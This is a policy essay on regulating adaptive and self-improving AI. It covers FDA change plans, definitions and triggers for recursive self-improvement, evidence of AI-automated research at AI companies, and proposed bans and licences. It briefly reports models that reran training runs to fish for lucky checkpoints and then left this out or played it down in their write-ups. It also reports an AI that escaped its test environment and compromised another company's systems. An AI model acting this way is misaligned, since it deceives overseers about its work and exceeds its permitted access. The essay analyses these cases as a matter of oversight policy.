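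The number of devices with predetermined change control plans is rising in radiology, which accounts for most AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The FDA has refused to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review, which makes a plan more useful to anyone who expects to update such software.

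Public information about these plans is incomplete. In Dabek's sample, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a test protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The radiology review scored documentation out of 8. The average was 5, and some devices scored 0. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of deterioration that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may leave trade secrets out of these summaries, so the full plans could be more thorough, but hospitals and patients have only the summaries.

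The guidance allows for a device that keeps learning in use, because it covers changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". Staff at the FDA webinar suggested that manufacturers set clear boundaries for such updates. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on supervising adaptive medical AI, reports that manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorisation, and that even a change within an approved plan goes through controlled validation. The Fibresolve paper describes a locked device that its makers updated once. Medicine therefore offers some evidence about approving new versions in advance, but hardly any about approving a system that changes itself between examinations.

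### The stricter line in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been more cautious. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covered only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, which excluded systems that keep learning in operation. An airline could still get a better model, but only as a new version that had gone through approval. Manufacturers had no agreed method of showing that a model that learned in flight was safe enough to certify.

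The rules for aircraft and medical devices differ for good reasons. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, accident investigators would face the same problem as with the twelve hospitals' diverging copies. A doctor can also order a second test when a diagnosis looks wrong, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to respond. In practice, though, the two fields differ less than their rules do, because makers of medical devices have mostly chosen to lock their models anyway.

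### Should regulators monitor instead?

A locked model may not keep performing as it did in tests. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*, 2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that the choice between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks, and that the FDA's 2019 proposal missed them too.

They named three such risks. In covariate shift, the patients or equipment come to differ from those in the training data, for example when an eye clinic buys new cameras. In concept drift, the relationship between the data and the right answer changes, perhaps because doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis. A model may also be unstable, so that a tiny difference in the input produces a very different output. All three can affect a model whose weights never change. Babic and colleagues concluded that regulators should set up continuous, cooperative monitoring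 of how systems work in different and changing settings.

A locked device needs monitoring too, but locking makes mistakes easier to investigate. If a locked model starts making more mistakes, something around it must have changed, and investigators can rerun old cases to confirm that the model itself is unchanged. If the model has been learning freely, investigators must also find out whether the learning caused the mistakes, and the version that made them may no longer exist.

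Monitoring also misses some mistakes, as it did with the lender's refused applicants. If the eye-screening model clears a patient who has the disease, nobody may find out for years. The existing reporting system is little help. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual deterioration, because it is not an event that anyone has to report.

There is also no agreed measure of how much decline is too much. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) notes that current guidance does not specify how to quantify safety over time. It borrows measures from finance, including limits on the worst likely losses and on cumulative regret, the running total of how much worse a system's decisions have been than the best available ones. A regulator could review a system less often while it stayed well inside the limits and more often as it approached them. This would at least make "monitor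 continuously" specific enough for a regulator to tell when a manufacturer had broken the rule.

It is unclear whether the FDA has the legal power to require such monitoring. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has ordered the agency to assess what changes to its powers it would need to oversee how AI devices perform after release, and that some companies and other interested parties say its current powers are enough.

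### How far the medical model carries over to general-purpose AI

A change plan works for the eye-screening model because it has one job, and a few percentages measure most of what matters about it. A general-purpose model may draft a contract in one conversation and advise on medicines in the next. The developer cannot list every use, so it cannot set a pass mark for each.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) nevertheless treats the change plan as the central regulatory tool for the whole progression from ordinary retraining to medical agents that evolve by themselves. That is more than a plan can cover. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A self-evolving agent might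 involve all three.

The FDA already faces a smaller version of the problem with medical products built on generative AI. Few if any are on the market. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised one, although Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025. The disagreement may arise because UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but runs on a fixed protocol.

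In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to collect ideas before proposing any rules. It attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that generative AI devices accept open-ended questions and give variable answers, and that they can change through their prompts, safeguards and sources of information as well as their weights.

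The FDA is considering whether to examine such a device somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. A board tests a range of competencies and infers from the results how the doctor would handle cases it didn't test. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, lists ten elements that the agency might test. They include recognising an emergency, staying within the device's purpose when a user tries to push it further, admitting uncertainty, and performing equally well for different groups. After a change, the manufacturer would repeat the tests and compare the results with those from before the release.

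Developers of general-purpose AI could adopt this part of the medical approach most easily. A developer could promise that certain abilities and safeguards will stay within stated limits, whatever people use the model for. For instance, it could guarantee that each new version will refuse at least as many dangerous requests as the version outside examiners tested.

The approach still depends on the product having a particular use. The FDA would test the finished product for its intended medical use, "not the foundation model standing alone" (the general-purpose model on which other companies build). The pass marks would be based on that use. Even so, Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the agency has not explained how manufacturers should work out the design requirements on which pass marks depend. A developer with no particular use in mind would find it even harder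 to work out those requirements.

A medical product built on another company's foundation model has the same weakness as the lender's hosted model, because the supplier can change the model. Innolitics has suggested repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. The FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which the foundation-model developer would describe the model and commit to giving notice of updates, but it acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose. A strict regime would have to make the notice compulsory, because a manufacturer cannot keep to a change plan if it does not know that the model has changed.

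The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this because a trial before release tests only one version, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would also save money. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but been reluctant to make them.

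For a medical device the trade-off can be reasonable, since doctors can check a sample of its answers and the manufacturer can withdraw the device at the first signs of trouble. It is much riskier for a general-purpose model that might acquire a dangerous ability. If an update lets the model help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might not discover the problem until there is an attack.

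## Drawing a legal line around AI that improves AI

The European and American rules on changes to products start from a version that somebody has already assessed. When AI systems carry out AI research, the change happens earlier, inside a company, and often to a model that nobody outside the company has used or seen. A law on this activity has to define it without an approved version to compare against, and give an authority a way to notice that a company has started.

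### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Published definitions of recursive self-improvement agree that AI proposes, tests and adopts changes and that the improved system then repeats the process, but they differ on the role of people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a system that improves its own architecture, training process or code, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. This description does not mention people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reserves the term for a system that can develop its successor "fully autonomously". If a statute used that wording, a company could avoid the law by having one engineer approve each new version, even if the engineer understood little of it.

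The Chinese essay *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"; 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) adds the condition that each round must also make the system better at improving itself. A coding agent that fixes more bugs has only become better at its job, but it would count as an example of recursion if it rewrote its own tools and the next rewrite then went faster.

Even so, recursion need not lead to explosive growth. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to a system's score on some open-ended index, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each round instead adds 20% more than the last, ten rounds add about 260 points. Nobody can tell at the start which will happen, so a legal definition should apply once the loop is running, without requiring proof that it is speeding up.

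Several ordinary activities contain part of the loop:

| Activity | Who proposes the change | Who tests it | Who adopts it | Does the improved system run the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted coding | Usually a person | People and software | A person | No |
| Automated tuning | Software, within limits people set | Software | Software or a person | No |
| Training on AI-written data | A person | Mostly software | A person | Sometimes |
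| AI research with human sign-off | AI | AI | A person | Often |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI | AI | AI | Yes |

Automated tuning is decades old. Software might try 500 combinations of settings, such as how strongly each example changes the model's weights, and keep the combination that produces the fewest errors. The model trained with those settings does not run the next search. A law that covered tuning or AI-assisted coding would apply to nearly every machine-learning team.

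Training on AI-written data comes closer to AI improving AI. A model writes thousands of solutions to maths problems, software discards the wrong ones, and the developer trains the next model on the rest. That model may then write better solutions for its successor. But people chose the method, and the results can deteriorate. In R-Zero, a research system that trains a model partly on its own answers, those answers became less reliable.

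AI research with human sign-off is the hardest to classify. Suppose agents propose and run 500 experiments over a weekend, and on Monday a researcher decides which changes go into the next model. The researcher controls the loop if they study the evidence and sometimes refuse, but approving all 500 in an hour leaves about seven seconds for each. A statute therefore also has to define sign-off, including what the person must have seen and whether they had time to refuse.

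Some writers would draw the line at the model itself, but this would make a poor legal boundary because it would leave out improvements to the code around a model. Turing Post fairly describes today's self-improving agents as mostly changing their prompts, tools, memory and code, whereas true recursive self-improvement would change the data, architecture and training methods that produce models. In July 2026 the start-up Weco released AIDE², in which one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years. That gain came from code around a model, so a law based on Turing Post's distinction would not cover it, though Weco itself claims only the lowest of three levels of recursive self-improvement for AIDE².

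### Separating routine development from riskier set-ups

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, set up its initiative to find practical thresholds. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first essay in the series, examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. These questions are worth separating because a configuration could be dangerous without meeting any definition of recursive self-improvement.

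"Configuration" is a useful word because the same model can be routine in one set-up and worrying in another. Suppose a model suggests code in an engineer's editor, and the company then gives it access to thousands of chips, permission to start training runs, and authority to replace the running version of itself. Its weights haven't changed, so a test of the model alone would give the same result, but the company has removed most of the points at which a person could intervene.

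The institute expects recursive self-improvement to emerge gradually, as improvements in models, tools and agent coordination compound. If that is right, a regulator that examined companies only when they announced a new model would miss much of it. The institute acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, and it plans to develop thresholds and guidance with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies. Developers know the most about these systems but also have the most to lose from a low threshold, so a regulator would need its own evidence before adopting a threshold they helped write.

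### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed company figures. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

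The company also polled 130 research staff in March. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

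Anthropic's experiments are better evidence about research than its code counts are. In one, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

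Another experiment tested Claude's judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Claude's next step better than the researcher's in 64% of cases in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. This test favoured Claude because it used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. When Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

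OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If ten people worked an eight-hour day, their agents would have run for 248 hours in total. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) stresses that the figure measures running time, not discoveries. An agent that runs all day without making progress adds as much to the figure as one that finds a better training method.

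OpenAI has since described the agents' performance as a "jagged frontier" in *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from 18 November. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments as people direct. That is human-directed AI research, which already goes beyond assisted coding.

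Outside evidence is scarcer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks at the company, with what METR calls unprecedented access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

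METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends heavily on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that alternative analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI contributed 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so progress without its help would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate.

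METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the measure covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The public can reasonably treat the report as good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but not as a precise measure of how much.

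*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do research from beginning to end. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours (equal to one GPU, the usual AI chip, running for 3,000 hours) and no internet access. The models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

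Generously assessed, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up. Sol left it out of its write-up. Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better but still did not match the human method.

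Epoch's result is compatible with METR's, because AI can greatly speed up a laboratory where people choose the problems and check the answers, yet still do badly when left to find a new method alone. However, Epoch tested only one innovation, and it says that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Does "self-improvement" have a self?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also challenges the definition by asking what the "self" is. It might be one set of weights, the weights together with their tools, a family of models, or a whole company with its staff and data centres. If the self is a set of weights, a model that trains a successor has improved something other than itself, but if it is the company, AI laboratories have been improving themselves for years.

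The objection is partly technical. Salvaggio argues that every improvement loop needs some signal to replace human judgement. In coding and mathematics that signal is easy to get, because software can check the answer, and developers train models on such tasks. Better scores there do not show that a model can choose a research question or recognise a dead end. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not use feedback or start over when an approach had plainly failed. Salvaggio suggests that such a system, left alone, would resemble a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker.

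Anthropic had answered part of this some months earlier. It argued that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is good at that kind of work. Even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, it argued, each researcher could direct far more work than before. It also suggested that judgement may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. This last claim is a guess, and the 20% result is a reason to be cautious about it. The argument about incremental work is stronger, and METR's findings support it.

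Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, instead proposes using two terms. True recursive self-improvement would mean a system that understands and directly modifies itself, with fast feedback. AI-automated research would mean systems that run experiments on other systems without fully understanding them. Such research would be slower, but Lermen thinks it carries its own risk, that each generation drifts further from the goals its makers intended.

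Salvaggio's question is a good reason for legislators to leave the word "self" out of the operative text. For example, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves. A ban on a model improving "itself" would not apply, because Luna is neither Sol nor Sol's successor, but Sol would need the same skill to train a successor. A statute could instead cover any AI system that, without a person's decision, selects and adopts changes to a model or to the tools a model works with. An inspector could apply that wording without having to define "self".

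The technical half of the objection also leaves much for the law to regulate. Finding software vulnerabilities is a checkable task, because software can test whether an attack works. A loop that improved only at checkable tasks could still produce a system that is very good at hacking.

### Four possible triggers

A definition sets out what the law covers. A trigger is the fact that brings the duties into force, and an authority must be able to check it. The main candidates for a trigger are the amount of computation used in training, the model's measured ability at AI research, the share of work that no person reviews, and the size of the company. In the table, large developers are those whose flagship models exceed the compute threshold.

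| Case | Training compute | Measured ability | Unreviewed work | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's engineers check AI-written code before using it in the next flagship | Covered | Depends on the model | Not covered | Covered |
| A large developer's flagship trains a smaller model from a short prompt | Covered | Not covered at OpenAI's threshold | Covered | Covered |
| A start-up's agent, running on a rented model, rewrites its own tools every night | Start-up not covered | Supplier covered, if its model passes | Covered | Not covered |
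| A released model keeps learning at a customer's laboratory | Depends on training before release | Not covered if the ability develops later | Covered if customers must report | Developer covered, customer perhaps not |

**Training compute.** The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times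 higher, at 10²⁶.

Developers can calculate this figure in advance, which is a major advantage. But it measures the training of one model, whereas research consists of many smaller runs. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete about 10²² operations in Epoch's 3,000 hours, a thousandth of the EU threshold. Successful research would make the problem worse: if agents found a method that halved the computation needed, a new model as capable as one trained at the threshold would need only half as much, and the presumption would no longer apply to it.

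Learning after release would weaken this proxy further. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model that slowly gains an ability through use in a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory, after its developer has counted the operations. SB 53 counts later modifications too, but only those the developer makes. Rules aimed at companies instead of models have the same weakness, because the important changes may happen while customers use the model. This is still a future problem for the largest models, whose weights do not yet change in everyday use.

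**Measured ability.** A test of research skill measures the danger more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies one and places all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Sol could nevertheless post-train Luna. The classification may still be right, since post-training a small model is much easier than inventing a better method, but the result shows how much automated research can take place below a threshold that the company chose and applied itself. Tests also become less reliable over time, as Epoch found when newer models already had the answer.

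An authority could measure the acceleration of the whole company instead, but Anthropic's attempt at something similar shows how difficult this is. Its public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version that it might plausibly exceed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, judging that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz,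 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

If a statute set the trigger at twice the earlier rate, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would not establish whether the rate was above or below the trigger. Whichever side had the burden of proof, the authority or the company, would therefore fail. A strict regime would put that burden on the company, which holds the data.

**Unreviewed work** is the trigger that fits the definition best, because it measures whether people still control the loop. It also reflects how much the remaining human work limits speed. Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people. If it takes over 90% of the work, the whole process becomes only about nine times as fast, because people still do the other 10% at their old pace. At 99% the process becomes 50 times as fast, and at 100% it becomes 100 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law,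 and Anthropic has already run into it, with human code review becoming a bottleneck. Removing the last reviewer therefore adds the most speed, and a rule that counted each percentage point equally would not account for this.

It is hard to decide what the law should count. AI does over 80% of the work at Anthropic measured by lines of code, and agents do about 76% at OpenAI measured by workdays (3.1 of every 4.1). Neither figure measures how much of the work a person checked. An automated reviewer also reads every proposed change at Anthropic, so a statute would have to specify that one AI approving another's work does not count as human review. Decisions are a better unit to count, because an inspector could ask who approved each change to a model's training, what evidence they had, and how often they refused.

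**Company size.** SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. Revenue is easy to check, and the rule spares small firms. But a revenue threshold doesn't depend on what a company is doing. Weco's eight-day experiment, for example, needed neither a giant company nor a new frontier model.

No single trigger handles all four cases, but different triggers can serve different purposes. Compute and revenue are good enough for deciding who must keep records and report, because they identify the companies where a failure would probably do the most harm. Stricter duties should begin when changes are adopted without a person's decision. The rules would still miss the start-up unless its model supplier or cloud provider also had to report unusual use. Bills that would ban recursive self-improvement outright need this line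 even more than a reporting rule does, because crossing it would be illegal.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

One bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would begin by collecting the missing measurements. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it with Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, according to his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The sponsors also cite an AI system that broke out of its test environment and compromised another company's systems, which no federal agency had been able to see in advance.

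Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would track how well AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Federal evaluators, chiefly CAISI, could request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work completed without human review and the methods behind those estimates. Federal tests before a model's release would have to cover its ability to do AI research.

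There is a good case for measuring first. Experts at a July 2025 workshop remained divided on how far the automation of AI research could go. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) summarises the workshop and sets out what new evidence could help. At present, companies choose what to publish. Anthropic counts merged lines and OpenAI counts agent-workdays, so their figures can't be compared. Asking companies for their methods as well as their estimates would let CAISI see whether they had counted a seven-second approval as a review.

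The bill is weak because it relies on testing agreements between companies and government. Whitesides describes its purpose as understanding who trains and improves models "when frontier labs partner with federal evaluators". A company without such an agreement might not have to answer, and a power to request figures is weaker than a power to compel them. METR, for instance, saw the data because Anthropic allowed it to, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. The requirement to test before release also comes late for a model that a company uses only to build the next one, though the request for internal figures could partly make up for this.

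Measurement also takes time, because an authority needs at least two comparable readings to detect acceleration. If it collected them a year apart, the second would arrive after the summer of 2027, the date that some of the estimates reported by Hashim and colleagues give for AI training its successors autonomously. Quarterly reports would be more useful, together with a duty to notify CAISI at once when a company first lets an AI system adopt changes to a model without a person's approval. The bill contains neither this notification duty nor a power to stop the work, so even after a clear warning, Congress would have to pass another law.

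## Bans and licences for self-improving AI

The sponsors of two other bills in Congress would forbid the most dangerous work without waiting for better measurements, and decide later how much of it to allow.

Suppose a company wants its agents to select and adopt changes to its next model without a person deciding. A permanent ban makes this illegal however good the company's safeguards are. A conditional ban makes it illegal until conditions listed in the law are met, such as the creation of an agency or the publication of safety rules. Under a licence, the company may go ahead once an authority gives permission, and the authority can attach terms or withdraw permission.

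A company can earn a licence through its own efforts, but it usually cannot end a conditional ban, because the government has to meet the conditions. If Congress created the required agency but never funded it, the ban would last indefinitely, even though no one had voted for a permanent ban.

### Two bills in Congress

The Human Control Over AI Act, proposed by Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would ban recursively self-improving models. It would also ban any model that, acting on its own, alters its goals or the controls that contain it and shut it down. Both bans would last until the government had safeguards in place and an agency had approved the activity. The same agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before a release, and employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties. These details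 come from a summary that Khanna shared with CNBC in late September, which Stan (2026) describes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. They may change, because at the end of September Khanna planned to introduce the bill but had not yet done so.

The part about shutdown controls is easier to enforce, because an inspector can see from code and logs whether a model has altered the mechanism that turns it off. The other part requires a definition of "recursively improve", which is hard to write, as discussed in the previous section. If the ban covers only models that act on their own, a developer may also be able to avoid it by having an engineer approve each change in seven seconds.

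Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It did not yet have a bill number (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department is running and has written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, which amounts to licensing.

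The permanent ban covers more than the bill's title suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks. Ordinarily, a system that matches people is called artificial general intelligence, and only one that exceeds them is called superintelligence. Under the bill's definition, an AI that only matched a competent employee at accounting, translation and programming could be banned permanently.

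The summary doesn't specify which people the system must match. If the standard is a typical adult, today's best models arguably meet it already over a broad range of written tasks. If the standard is a good AI researcher, Epoch AI's experiment suggests that the models it tested fell short. The definition also includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. Weco's AIDE² made a large gain by rewriting the code around a model, so a developer could not be sure that a model below the threshold would stay below it once customers had it.

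One reason to start a ban before AI is clearly superhuman is that a later ban would require testing a system that might already be too capable to test safely. But regulators would need a way to lift an early ban. The ban on systems that only equal people could therefore be conditional, so that regulators could lift it when they had learned more, and the permanent ban could apply to systems well beyond human ability.

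The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. The last comes closest to self-improvement, but read literally it might cover an agent that saves a new script for itself. The deception criterion is also broad, because almost any capable language model can deceive someone if asked to. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that favours confronting the risks of superintelligence, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, and called for a more measured approach.

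### California's proposed cap

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package from the same day that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Becker's Act would limit such work without stopping it. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the Act would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI companies could devote to recursive self-improvement, and would make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

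The cap limits how a company divides its chips more than how much research it does. Under a 10% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 of them for self-improvement, and if it doubled its chips it could use 20,000. The waiting period limits the number of generations. If each model takes two months to build, a company can go through six generations a year, but a one-month wait after each reduces that to four. The wait gives people more time to examine each model before it helps to make the next.

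A cap also works better than a ban when the definition of self-improvement is vague. If a company and an inspector disagree about whether a batch of experiments counts as self-improvement, the answer determines whether the company broke the law under a ban, but may only change the company's share from 8% to 9% under a cap.

### ControlAI's three licences

In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a fuller licensing scheme for the United Kingdom. The scheme would turn the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

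| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must show or do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers whose training exceeds 10²⁵ operations | Present detailed plans for reducing risk that match the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, including how to shut down a system that poses unacceptable risk |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ operations a second | Track hardware and check who the customers are |
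| Application | Developers who build applications on a licensed model | Keep any modifications within the safety rules, particularly if they make the model more capable; approval is automatic if they add no significant ability |

The compute licence has by far the widest reach. A facility would cross the threshold with only 100 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would need more than three years to complete a training run large enough to require a training licence, but it could supply the computing for Epoch AI's 3,000-hour research test in about 30 hours. The training licence would not cover automated research on that scale. The compute licence would at least require the data centre's operator to know who was paying for it, though the operator might still not know what the experiments were for.

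The application licence resembles the change plans for medical devices in that small updates go through automatically and large ones need a decision. This would be hard to apply to continual learning. A product that updated every five hours, as Composer does, would have almost five new versions a day, and someone would have to decide whether each version's gain in ability was significant. ControlAI does not define "significant". The developer would presumably decide first, like the lender that judges its own credit-scoring updates.

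ControlAI would prohibit self-improvement rather than license it, even below the thresholds. The rule would stop any AI system from improving or building another, "particularly those not directly written by humans". Nobody writes a neural network's weights directly, so the rule could cover Claude's contributions to Anthropic's training code as well as Sol's training of Luna. Even a company with excellent safeguards could not get permission unless the regulator's board used its power to define the prohibited capabilities more narrowly.

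The regulator would also ban AI that surpasses people in general tasks, systems that escape their designated environment, and any system whose developer could not make a robust safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

ControlAI's board could order the shutdown of a model or application, but the proposal has no separate grounds or procedure for revoking a licence. A regulator would need both, because a data centre that failed to check one customer's identity might deserve a suspended licence even when no model needs to be shut down. The digitally signed certificate proposed in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) is a better template. It has an expiry date, and an authority can suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a drift in the model's behaviour or a change in the rules. For a self-improving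 system, the certificate should also expire after a set number of rounds of self-improvement, because a fast loop could produce a very different system long before the expiry date.

### Licensing without a licensing law

In 2026 the US government began to control the release of frontier models without a licensing statute. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for reviewing them. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and Just Security pointed out that it could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

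Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Brennan Center (2026), the government formally barred foreigners from using Fable 5, but in practice the public lost access to both models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that the government gave "about 90 minutes' notice". The models returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

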